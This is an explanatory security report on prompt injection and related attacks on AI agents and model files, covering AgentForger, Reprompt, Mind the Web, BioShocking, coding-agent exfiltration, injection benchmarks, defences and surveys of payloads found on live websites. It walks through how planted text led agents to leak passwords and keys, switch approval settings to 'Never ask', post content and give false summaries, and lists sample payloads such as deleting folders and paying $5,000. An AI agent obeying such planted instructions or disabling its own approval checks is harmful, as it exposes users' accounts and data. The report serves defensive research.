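Pluto Security recommends that users search downloaded configurations for `_attn_implementation_internal`, which has no good reason to be there. Users can also compare a copied or converted model's `tokenizer.json` with the original publisher's file. If a new architecture or vocabulary has no original for comparison, someone has to read the files.

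**Offline loading** means downloading the model first and then loading it without network access. It would have stopped an attack using CVE-2026-4372 from fetching a kernel, but not from using one already on the machine. The operator should cut off the network for the whole process instead of relying on the library's offline setting, because that setting controls only the library's own downloads, and malicious code in a pickle file can open a connection itself.

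**Isolated loading** limits the damage when other defences fail. Pluto Security recommends loading models in a container with no access to the host's credentials, no outbound network and very limited access to files. Code from a malicious model could still run there, but it would have little to steal and no easy way to send it out. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, adds that machines used for loading models shouldn't store long-lived keys. A user can also convert pickle weights to safetensors inside such a container and copy out only the result, so that the container also limits the damage from any flaw in the conversion tool.

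Isolation protects much less against an edited tokenizer, because the file loads normally and runs no code that the container could block. The harm comes later, when the model writes a URL and an agent's tool opens it, often on another machine that has network access and the user's credentials.

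## When does an agent act on what a link or page tells it?

Many agents can send email, post messages, edit files and change account settings as well as fetch web pages. A stranger can trigger these actions in two ways. A link can carry a command that the agent receives as if the user had typed it, or the agent can fetch an ordinary page that contains a prompt injection.

A command in a link reaches the model only if the user clicks the link, but ordinary software then delivers it every time. Instructions in a page's text can reach the model without a click, when the user gives the agent a task that leads to the page, but the agent acts on them only if the model wrongly treats them as part of its task.

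### A link that built an agent

Employees can use ChatGPT's Workspace Agents to create agents that work in Outlook, Gmail, Slack, Google Drive, SharePoint and Teams. These agents can run on a schedule. An employee describes the agent in a chat with a builder. Normally the employee also connects the accounts, decides which actions need approval, tests the agent and publishes it.

Zenity Labs, which also recorded the requests to Ollama servers, found that a single link could complete this whole process. The builder's web address could include the name of a template and an opening instruction. When the page loaded, it submitted the instruction immediately instead of leaving it in the text box for the user to read. An attacker could therefore write out a complete set of orders, put them in a link to chatgpt.com and email it to an employee. In Zenity Labs' demonstration, called AgentForger, one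 click had these results:

1. The builder created an agent from a "chief of staff" template.
2. It attached accounts that the employee had connected to ChatGPT in the past, so no new consent screen appeared.
3. It changed the approval setting from "Always ask", the default for actions such as sending email, to "Never ask".
4. It published the agent with several hourly schedules, spaced so that the agent would run every five minutes.
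5. It started the agent at once in Preview Mode, which sounds like a rehearsal but acts on the real accounts.

On each run, the agent checked the employee's inbox for messages from the attacker, followed the instructions in them and emailed back the results. The runs would continue even if the employee closed the page and never opened ChatGPT again.

Zenity Labs then gave the agent instructions an attacker might send. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the agent listed the company's people, projects and meetings. It also found a board presentation that mentioned planned layoffs, a staff list with pay details, and a database password in Slack. It sent colleagues a Teams message in the employee's name, directing them to a fake login page. Another test produced a request to approve a transfer of $242,500.

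The attack worked only if the victim clicked the link while logged in to ChatGPT, had access to Workspace Agents and had at least one connected account. The usual advice to check where a link leads would not have helped, because this link led to the real ChatGPT site.

Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the address that carried the instruction. Zenity announced its findings on 23 July in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026). TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that no abuse was detected.

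The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI will retire Agent Builder on 30 November 2026. This may be a different product from the one Zenity Labs attacked, because the article describes Agent Builder as a drag-and-drop canvas, while Zenity Labs attacked a builder that works by conversation.

### From a forged request to a forged agent

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) is an older attack in which a stranger gets a user's browser to send a request that the user didn't intend. Suppose a user who is logged in to a bank visits a page on another site, and that page contains a hidden form addressed to the bank. When the page submits the form, the browser may attach the bank's cookie, so the transfer request looks like it came from the customer. Websites commonly defend against this by putting an unpredictable value in their forms and rejecting requests without it. The other site can't read the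 value, so it can't produce a valid request.

Zenity Labs classifies AgentForger as cross-site request forgery (CSRF) because a stranger's link started changes inside the user's logged-in session. A classic forgery produces one unwanted action, such as a transfer, whereas AgentForger produced an agent that kept working and accepted new instructions.

The common defence of requiring a secret value in the request might not have stopped it. ChatGPT's own page took the instruction out of the address and submitted it, so the page would presumably have included the secret value too. Browsers can also withhold cookies from requests that other sites start, but they usually still send them when a user clicks a link, because otherwise people who followed a link to a site would find themselves logged out.

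ChatGPT needed some sign that the user wanted the builder to carry out the instruction. The page could have put the text in the box and waited for the user to press a button. Someone in a hurry may still send a long instruction without reading it.

Zenity Labs also criticises the builder for letting the instruction change approval settings and schedules. The approval setting was meant to stop an agent from quietly sending mail, but anyone who could give the builder an instruction could turn it off, so the setting protected the user only when the instruction was not malicious.

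### Other links that carry prompts

Many assistants accept a prompt in a link, just as search engines accept a query, so that people can bookmark a question or put an "ask the assistant" button on a page. Microsoft's Copilot ran such a prompt as soon as the page loaded (Windows Central, 2026). In an attack called Reprompt, Varonis used this to make Copilot send data to an outside server. Copilot would normally have refused to open the address, but the researchers found wording that got past the refusal.

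Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026. The attack did not affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Varonis' *Reprompt*. Varonis later found SearchLeak, an attack on the enterprise product that began the same way. In October 2025 the browser-security company LayerX also showed that a link could carry a malicious prompt to Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, according to the newsletter aicentral.

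Companies already use links with hidden instructions for advertising. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons whose links ask an assistant for a summary but also tell it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If someone clicks the button and the assistant stores these instructions, they could influence its answers long afterward. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

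### Instructions in a comment

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) built a travel site about European cities where visitors could leave comments. Acting as attackers, they posted comments containing instructions, as text or inside images. They then gave four agents ordinary tasks, such as summarising a page.

The researchers presented their comments as help with the task, rather than bluntly ordering the agent to ignore the user. For example, they wrote that the page was out of date and that a fuller version was available elsewhere. An agent that followed this advice could treat visiting the other page as part of making a good summary.

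The harm depended heavily on where each agent ran:

| Agent | Browser it used | What the researchers made it do |
|---|---|---|
| Do Browser | The user's own browser, as an extension | Join a video call with the camera and microphone on, post on Twitter, and send out a saved Facebook password |
| Browser Use | A fresh browser on the user's computer | Send out a file from the computer |
| OpenAI Operator | A remote browser that could keep logins between sessions | Post a comment, move to another site, and give a false summary |
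| OpenOperator | A remote browser that kept no logins | Reload a page until it crashed |

Shapira and colleagues name these products but don't give their versions. Users can choose the underlying model in Do Browser and Browser Use, and the researchers tried several, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Attacks on Browser Use succeeded in at least 80% of trials. These models are now old, so the demonstrations are better evidence of what an agent's access makes possible than of how easily a current model is misled.

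The Facebook test shows how an agent can expose a secret that the model would not normally see. The injected instructions sent Do Browser to a Facebook login form, where the browser filled in the saved user name and password as it would for the user. The password appeared as dots until Do Browser changed the field to show plain text. Do Browser then read the password and sent it to the researchers' server. Password managers usually protect users by filling in a password only on the right site, but that didn't help here because the agent had opened Facebook's real form. The researchers used test accounts throughout.

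In the video-call test, the user had previously allowed the calling site to use the camera and microphone, and Do Browser inherited that permission. Its displayed reasoning was that joining the call would help it write a better summary.

Operator had more protection. OpenAI had trained its model on safety risks specific to web agents, used a detector for prompt injections, and made Operator ask the user before steps such as submitting a form. The researchers found it much harder to make Operator post a comment without asking. They succeeded when the user's request said the user was going for coffee and wanted Operator to handle the task "end-to-end". Operator then posted an embarrassing comment as part of its summary task, without warning. It was also less likely to warn or ask when a comment on the page was phrased as a recommendation rather than an order.

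The researchers reported the attacks to all four vendors before submitting their paper. Browser Use acknowledged that protection needs several layers, such as lists of permitted sites and accounts with limited privileges. The paper includes no reply from the other three.

### A puzzle that ended in a private repository

In June 2026 LayerX published an attack on AI browsers called BioShocking. LayerX tested it on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, but does not give version numbers.

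The user visited the attacker's page and asked the agent to solve a puzzle there. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent had learned this rule, the next step in the puzzle was to open another page on the same site and copy some text. That page redirected the browser to a GitHub code repository at the user's employer. Because the user was logged in to GitHub, the repository opened, and the agent copied login details for a server. The agent then gave them to the attacker's page to win the game. All six products completed the attack. The login details came from a harmless file LayerX had set up for the test.

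LayerX argues that the agents stopped applying their safety rules because they had accepted the logic of a game. This is plausible, but the company does not report testing the same final request without the puzzle. The redirect may also have mattered. The instruction named a page that seemed to belong to the game, and the private repository appeared only after the agent had agreed to open that page. A browser alert that the agent had moved to a different site, where the user was logged in, might have stopped the attack without any change to the model.

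LayerX's record of the vendors' responses is mixed:

| Product | Date of LayerX's report | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude extension for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Attempted fix failed |

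Going by these dates, the tests were about five to eight months old when LayerX published them, so the table may not reflect how the products behave now. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) repeats LayerX's account and says that Infosecurity Magazine had asked the vendors for comment, but it doesn't include any replies.

### Coding agents that fetch pages and read files

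A coding agent usually works on the developer's own computer, with tools to read and change files and run commands. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents, studying their code where possible and watching the messages between the agents and their models. The researchers were still reporting flaws to the vendors, so they call the agents A1 to A8.

Four of the eight (A1, A4, A5 and A7) had a built-in tool for fetching web pages. A1's tool always asked the user for approval before fetching, but A4's did not. Lee and colleagues name only A4 as lacking this check, which implies that A5 and A7 also asked, though the paper doesn't describe those two separately.

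A fetch tool that runs without the user's approval can both bring in malicious instructions and send data out. If the agent has no other tools, it can leak only what is already in its context. In A4, that context included details of the computer, information about the project and the contents of the developer's open files.

File access widens the leak to most of the computer. A4 could read files outside the project folder without approval, such as the private keys that developers use to log in to servers. An attack could then run in three steps:

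1. The developer's question leads A4 to fetch a page, and text on the page tells it to read a key file.
2. A4 reads the file, which puts the key into the model's context.
3. A4 fetches another address with the key inside it.

A4 would not ask the developer about any of these steps. It could also write files outside the project, which an attacker could use to add a command to the programs that run at startup. The damage would then continue after the agent had finished.

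Blocking the fetch tool doesn't necessarily stop an agent from leaking data. A2 had no built-in fetch tool, but it could read files outside the project and draw diagrams that could load images from the web. The researchers planted instructions in an issue, a public comment that developers use to report bugs. After retrieving the issue, A2 read an API key from a settings file and drew a diagram with the key in an image address.

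Requiring approval for fetches may not be enough either. When a user of A1 approved a fetch, the page could contain instructions to edit a settings file in the project. A1 could change project files without approval, and that file controlled whether its other actions needed approval. After the edit, A1 could run the attacker's commands without approval.

Add-on programs could also bypass A1's prompt about fetching, because A1 let them provide tools and set whether those tools needed approval. Of the ten most-installed add-ons that provided tools, seven did not require approval, including a web search tool from Microsoft.

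The researchers could run commands of their choice through five agents and take files from anywhere on the computer through four, all without user approval. They reported 15 issues to vendors, two of which received CVE numbers and fixes. Vendors dismissed some others as intended behaviour, mostly because the user has to start the task that leads to the attack. Lee and colleagues reply that developers routinely search the web and copy other people's projects. Their reply is persuasive because a developer who asks for a web search has not agreed to let the agent follow instructions in the results to read private keys.

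### What makes one attack worse than another

Similar text can cause a wasted minute or a stolen account, depending on the agent's permissions. OpenOperator crashed when it was misled, but a misled A4 could hand over a developer's keys because it had access to the developer's files. Permissions matter even when the task doesn't require them, such as camera access for an agent summarising a page about a city.

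Shared logins have a similar effect. LayerX's redirect was dangerous because the agents were using browsers already logged in to GitHub. In a fresh browser, the same redirect would have led to a login page or an error. However, several large products run the agent in the user's own logged-in sessions by design. According to aicentral, these include Comet, Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Codex extension, and Claude in Chrome has passed seven million downloads.

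A separate browser is safer but less useful, because the user has to log in again for any task that involves an account. The agent can then misuse that account, but a user who logs in to a travel site for one booking exposes only that site, not their email or their employer's code.

The third factor is whether the agent asks for approval before the harmful step. Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could imitate a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, which could then read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because the reading then happened silently. The attack required an extension on the victim's computer, not a link or page, but the two ratings differ only because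 of the approval setting.

### The argument over approval prompts

LayerX recommends that an AI browser ask the user before it reads anything from a logged-in account. It says a simple question about copying data from GitHub would have stopped its attack. Only the user knows what they wanted, and someone who asked for help with a puzzle would probably be surprised by a question about their employer's code. If ordinary software asks the question, rather than the model, the protection works even when an attacker has completely misled the model.

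The main objection is that users approve things they cannot judge. When A1 asks to fetch a page, the user usually hasn't seen it and can't know what instructions it contains. The request may show a long web address without revealing that the address contains an encoded key. Shapira and colleagues point out that an attacker can also make a step look helpful. If a comment says that a page has moved, opening the new address seems reasonable, so the agent may do it without asking. If the agent does ask, the user may find the step just as reasonable.

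An agent that asks questions often also saves the user less work. Operator sometimes paused for actions that users expected it to take automatically. A user who tires of this may tell the agent to finish alone, as in the coffee example, or choose a setting such as "Act without asking". OpenAI's warnings about unverified links also leave work to the user, who has to decide whether an unfamiliar address is safe.

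None of these researchers tested approval prompts on real users, so their work doesn't show how many people would have refused. The demonstrations do suggest asking for approval at the step that does the harm, when the user can see what will be sent and where. A user can probably answer "Do you want to send this password to a site you have never used?" but not "Do you want to open this page?" Asking only at harmful steps would also interrupt users less.

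The agent must not be able to turn off requests for the user's approval. AgentForger's instructions changed the approval setting through the builder, and A1 could overwrite the file that held its setting. A3, another of the coding agents, let the model decide whether each command needed approval by setting a value in the tool call, and injected text could lead the model to set that value to "false". A safer design would keep the setting in software or files that the agent cannot change, and let only the user change it.

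Shapira and colleagues suggest using a second model to check actions before they happen. It would see only the user's original request and the proposed action, so text on the page could not reach it directly. It could block a Twitter post during a summary task without interrupting the user. But it would have trouble with vague requests, such as asking the agent to handle a task from start to finish, because many actions could plausibly be part of the task. Showing the second model the agent's reasoning would give it more context, but the reasoning might repeat the attacker's text.

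Some attacks offer no useful point at which to ask the user for approval. In one test, Operator read a comment stating that the visible page was only a layout test, and it gave the user a summary about New York City instead of the page's real contents. The user had asked Operator to read the page and summarize it, and Operator took no other action.

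## How often do the attacks succeed in tests and appear on the open web?

Most of the attacks described so far are demonstrations, which researchers publish once they have found wording that works. Measuring how often an attack succeeds requires repeating it under fixed conditions and counting both successes and failures. Published success rates range from 0% to almost 100%, depending on the model, the number of attempts and how much the test setting helps the attacker.

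### A small model that leaked in most runs

Lan and colleagues built an agent on their own machines with qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and gave it the single task of summarising a web page. The software fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the model's context, which also held a made-up secret key. The page contained instructions to send the key in a web request, supposedly to check the connection. A second server stood in for the attacker's and recorded what it received.

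The researchers varied three things:

- **Position:** the instructions were in the page's title, description, main text or link text.
- **Route:** the agent reached the page directly or through redirects.
- **Method:** the instructions asked for the key in one request or in four pieces.

The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). The position and the route made little difference. The attack succeeded in 238 of 240 runs when the instructions required a single request, but in 185 of 240 when they required four pieces, probably because the model had more steps to get wrong.

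In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer gave no sign of the attack, so a safety test that checked only the answers would have missed them.

The researchers also ran 120 controls with harmless pages, and the agent never contacted the attacker's server. This supports their view that the injected text caused the requests. The test is easy to pass, though, because harmless pages don't contain the attacker's address, so the agent would have had to guess it.

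The 88.1% figure can't be applied directly to other agents. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their setting favours the attacker. The key was already in the context, so the model didn't have to search for it, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) only explained how to use the tools. But the injected text was crude, and a determined attacker would have tried something more persuasive.

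The paper's figures for the four-piece attack contain an error. It defines Leak@k as the share of runs in which any part of the secret appears in the first k requests. Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1, because the first three requests include the first one, yet the paper reports 26.3% for Leak@1 and 15.8% for Leak@3. Its claim that splitting the key cuts leakage per request by 73% relies on the Leak@1 figure, so it needs checking too.

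They also define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all four pieces arrive, but don't report it, so it is unclear how often an attacker would have recovered the whole key. In their worked example, even all four pieces together contain only 16 of the key's 20 characters.

### Comparing defences

Lan and colleagues then tested eight defences against the simplest version of the attack, with the instructions in the page's main text, no redirects and a single request. They ran each condition 30 times:

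| Defence | Runs with an attempt to send the key | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt that forbids following web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
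| All defences together | 0% | 0% |

The stricter system prompt helped, but the agent still leaked the key in 20 of 30 runs. Adding the tags reduced this to 17, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 47% to 83% for the prompt alone and 37% to 75% for the prompt with tags.

The same caution applies to the zeros, because an attack that fails 30 times out of 30 could still have a true success rate as high as 11.6%, using a 95% interval. This uncertainty matters less for the allowlist because its protection doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The model tried to send the key in every run, and ordinary code blocked the request every time because the host wasn't on the list.

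However, the researchers tested the allowlist only against `evil-collector.net`, an attacker's host that nobody would have put on the list. They didn't test an attack through a permitted host that fetches URLs for anyone, which is how EchoLeak got past Microsoft's policy. They do warn that open redirects and compromised sites could defeat an allowlist.

"Redirect detection" was mainly a filter on suspicious addresses. It blocked bare IP addresses, eight top-level domains (the last part of a host name, such as `.xyz`) and paths containing words such as "steal" or "collect". In the paper's examples, the attacker's path is `/collect` and the host is neither a bare IP address nor in a blocked domain, so the filter probably caught the attack only because of the word "collect". An attacker could have avoided this by renaming the path. The test also involved no redirects, so it provides no evidence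 about detecting them.

The drop in attempts with the two content filters is harder to explain. The attempt rate fell from 100% to 23.3% with the word filter and to zero with the other. A filter that inspects outgoing requests acts only after the model attempts one, so it shouldn't change the attempt rate.

Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes encoded the key, which would have hidden it from the word filter. But requests containing an encoded key should then have reached the attacker, and none did. They also suggest that the model avoided random-looking values because of the monitoring, but they describe nothing that would have revealed the monitoring to the model.

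The second filter may have a simpler problem. It blocked values longer than ten characters if their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the characters are, exceeded 4 bits per character. The sample key printed in the paper has an entropy of about 3.85 bits per character, so the filter would have let it through. If this test used that key, something else must have prevented the leak.

The comparison suggests that warnings in the prompt did not reliably protect this model, while a check on the destination stopped it from contacting a host that was clearly not on the list of allowed hosts. The filters should also be tested against an attacker who knows how they work.

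### Can a model recognise a bad address?

An agent could also protect itself by refusing to open suspicious links. In *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They took real malicious websites from public blocklists and disguised their addresses by changing the subdomain, path and query string while keeping the registered domain, which determines who owns the site.

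Some of the disguises imitated a well-known site. For example, `www.famous-shop.com.files.example` starts like a shop's address but belongs to whoever owns `files.example`. Others put a reassuring description in the address, such as a claim that the site was a popular delivery service. The descriptions worked better, with an average acceptance rate of 71.5%, compared with 60.9% for the imitations. Kong and colleagues suggest that models' training data includes enough genuine addresses of famous sites for the models to detect odd ones.

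The benchmark contains 61,845 disguised addresses in ten everyday settings, such as parcel tracking and job searches. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. Overall acceptance rates ranged from 32.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 99.9% for Mixtral, even though the prompt told the models to look out for attacks. GPT-4o accepted about 38%, while the smaller GPT-4o mini accepted about 91%.

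These rates partly reflect how the researchers built the benchmark. When a model accepted less than 10% of the addresses in a setting, they used another model to work out why the disguises had failed and write better ones. Before this step, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only about 14%. The higher figure is a fair estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but not of how often the model would accept an ordinary phishing link.

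The test messages also presented the links as trustworthy. The parcel-tracking message, for instance, called its link "the official tracking page". A model that accepted the link may have relied more on the message than on the address.

Kong and colleagues mostly judged success from the model's written answer, without opening the sites. In a separate check, they asked the agent Browser Use, running Qwen-Plus, to open three of the disguised addresses, and it did. The sites contained only advertisements. These visits confirm that the addresses worked, but can't show how often an agent would open such a link on its own.

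The researchers also built a detector, URLGuard, by training Llama 2 on 280 labelled addresses, half of them malicious. The malicious training addresses all came from the shopping setting, and the researchers tested URLGuard on the other nine settings. In seven of these, acceptance of malicious addresses fell from at least 94% to between 0% and 14%. URLGuard was much weaker in the other two, still accepting 61% of malicious addresses for music recommendations and 70% for weather.

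These results only count the malicious addresses that got through. A detector that rejected every address would score perfectly, so its usefulness also depends on how many honest links it blocks, which Kong and colleagues don't report. A detector also can't identify a bad site from an ordinary-looking address. For the imitation attacks, a few lines of code that extract the registered domain and compare it with the expected one would be more dependable than a model's judgment.

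### Results for current models

In tests, the largest commercial models have mostly been less vulnerable than the models Lan and colleagues used. Lan and colleagues had expected stronger models to be at least as vulnerable, because such models follow instructions better and use tools more reliably.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 5. The test measured how often an attacker succeeded with one attempt and within 15:

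| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not quoted | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not quoted | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not quoted | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | not quoted | 20.8% |

According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security company Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and controlling a computer through its screen, and draws on 1,130 attacks. It replaced an older benchmark that could no longer be used to compare Claude models because they had become too hard to attack.

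The attacks seem to have come from a fixed collection, so the attackers probably didn't revise them after seeing how Opus 5 responded. An attacker who can revise attacks this way should succeed more often. Anthropic also helped design a test on which its own models did better than others, although the involvement of two government institutes makes deliberate favouritism less likely.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document. Anthropic ran its agent safety tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison, but that is a different problem from instructions in a web page.

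The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a separate test of browser agents in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios. Older models did much worse in *Mind the Web*. But if the trials were independent, zero successes in 129 would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.8%, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often than any in the test. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

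The figures for Google's Gemini 4 come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models from many developers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, puts the chance of compromise across 15 attacks at 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude models had slightly higher rates, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was at the high end, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

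Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the conclusions. It also works with some of the developers it rates. It helped build Anthropic's benchmark and developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, which still received the worst score. Neither news report describes the 15 attacks or mentions whether Gray Swan adapted them to each model, so a Gemini score from the tracker can't be ranked against an Opus 5 score from the system card.

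An agent that runs on an open model may therefore not resist injections as well as one that runs on the best commercial models. An open model from late 2026 can be about as easy to mislead as the small model that Lan and colleagues tested.

OpenAI's figures in the table are for models older than GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which discusses OpenAI's system card for the newer models, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in real use, so a low attack success rate is less reassuring.

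OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they failed too rarely for the tests to be informative. OpenAI therefore used self-play, in which models improve by practising against each other, to train a model called GPT-Red that finds attacks automatically. Such an attacker can search for a model's particular weaknesses, so it should give a more realistic measure of robustness than a fixed list of attacks.

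### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attack that rarely succeeds on one attempt can become likely to succeed if the attacker keeps trying. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

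Results for the next model, Opus 4.6, depended on what the agent was doing. VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% with them.

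The Opus 5 figures don't reliably predict the success rate over 100 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 3.0% over 15 attempts and about 18% over 100. The measured rate for 15 attempts was only 2.0%, which suggests that successes cluster in a few weak scenarios. An attacker who found one of these would succeed much more often than average, while repeated attempts in other scenarios might achieve little.

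An attacker on the web can reach many agents with one page, so they don't need to try the same victim repeatedly. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, about 20 will, even though a developer testing the model would see it resist about 998 attacks out of 1,000.

### How common are injections on web pages?

Khodayari and colleagues searched for prompt injections in about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. Their software looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions.

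The search found 27,860 matches. Many came from harmless pages, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers sorted the matches into groups and reviewed them by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections (43% of the matches) across 285 hosts and 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

The true number is probably higher. A search for known phrases misses injections with new wording, those in most other languages and those inside images. Common Crawl also covers little of what people see after logging in, such as social media feeds and private messages. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and send the crawler a clean page.

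Eight per million also doesn't measure an agent's chance of meeting an injection, because agents don't open pages at random, and an attacker targeting a particular victim can send an email or buy an advertisement. An AI assistant used only to summarise major news sites would probably meet fewer injections than average, because the rate was lower among the most popular domains.

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job listings. Only 1.8% were in comments and similar user contributions, which is where Shapira and colleagues placed theirs on their travel site.

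To learn more about what the injections were for, the researchers added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet. They had searched these services for the phrases directly, so the additions say nothing about how common injections are. The combined collection has 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Some have more than one aim, so the numbers below add up to more than the total:

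| Aim | Injections | A typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return thousands of random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this text |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a particular word in the reply |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Improve someone's reputation | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
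| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or a secret |

Of the 13 injections aimed at stealing data, nine targeted the system prompt and only four targeted secrets. Another 157, counted under disruption, contained destructive commands, such as commands to delete files or database tables. Most of the rest seem to come from people who don't want AI systems to copy their work, or who want to interfere with the systems that do.

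Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections, so a filter for those templates would catch most of those now on the web, but it would do little against an attacker who wrote something new.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. More than half were in HTTP headers, which browsers don't display, and others were in comments in the page's code or in text the same colour as the background. Of the pages the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

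Two companies published similar searches in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google used a store of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month. According to Khodayari and colleagues, Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 but did not estimate the share of pages affected. The rise could therefore represent a small number of new pages.

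### Do models obey the injections that are already there?

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the injections they had found. They picked 100 different injections at random, gave the pages containing them to 13 models and asked for a summary. Each model saw each page in four forms: plain text, HTML, the full server response with headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it.

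The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did so in 4.2% of runs and closed commercial models in 0.6%. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for HTML. In HTML, the model can see that a line comes from a hidden element or a comment, whereas in plain text the line looks like part of the article.

The models failed to produce a usable answer in 20.3% of the HTML runs, mainly because the pages were too long for them. These failures don't count as resisting the attack, so HTML is not simply the safer choice. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and then followed it anyway.

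Small models followed these injections most often when given plain text, and even then in only 8.0% of runs. The small model in Lan and colleagues' test sent out at least part of the key in 96.7% of runs with a single request. The tests used different models, but the instructions also differed. Lan and colleagues wrote theirs for an agent with a web tool and a key ready to send, while most injections on the web are generic commands aimed at any crawler that reads the page. The low success rate of injections now on the web is therefore weak evidence of how well a targeted attack would work.

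The models in the summary test also couldn't take actions such as sending an email or opening a link, so the test measured only whether the injected text changed what they wrote.

### Forcepoint's ten payloads

The security company Forcepoint looked closely at a few injections rather than counting them as Khodayari and colleagues did. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten that Forcepoint found on live websites by searching for four common phrases. Infosecurity Magazine covered them the next day in *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*.

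| What the text asked an AI system to do | Where it was |
|---|---|
| Send a secret API key | A comment in the page's code |
| Refuse to answer questions about the page, supposedly for copyright reasons | A hidden element |
| Open the site's administration page | A comment in the page's code |
| Send users to a particular website | Tiny, nearly transparent text |
| Credit the author, suggest hiring him and keep mentioning cows | A hidden paragraph in the footer |
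| Delete a folder of files, possibly backups | Visible text |
| Pay $5,000 through PayPal | A comment in the page's code |
| Produce content chosen by the page's author | Text hidden from sighted visitors |
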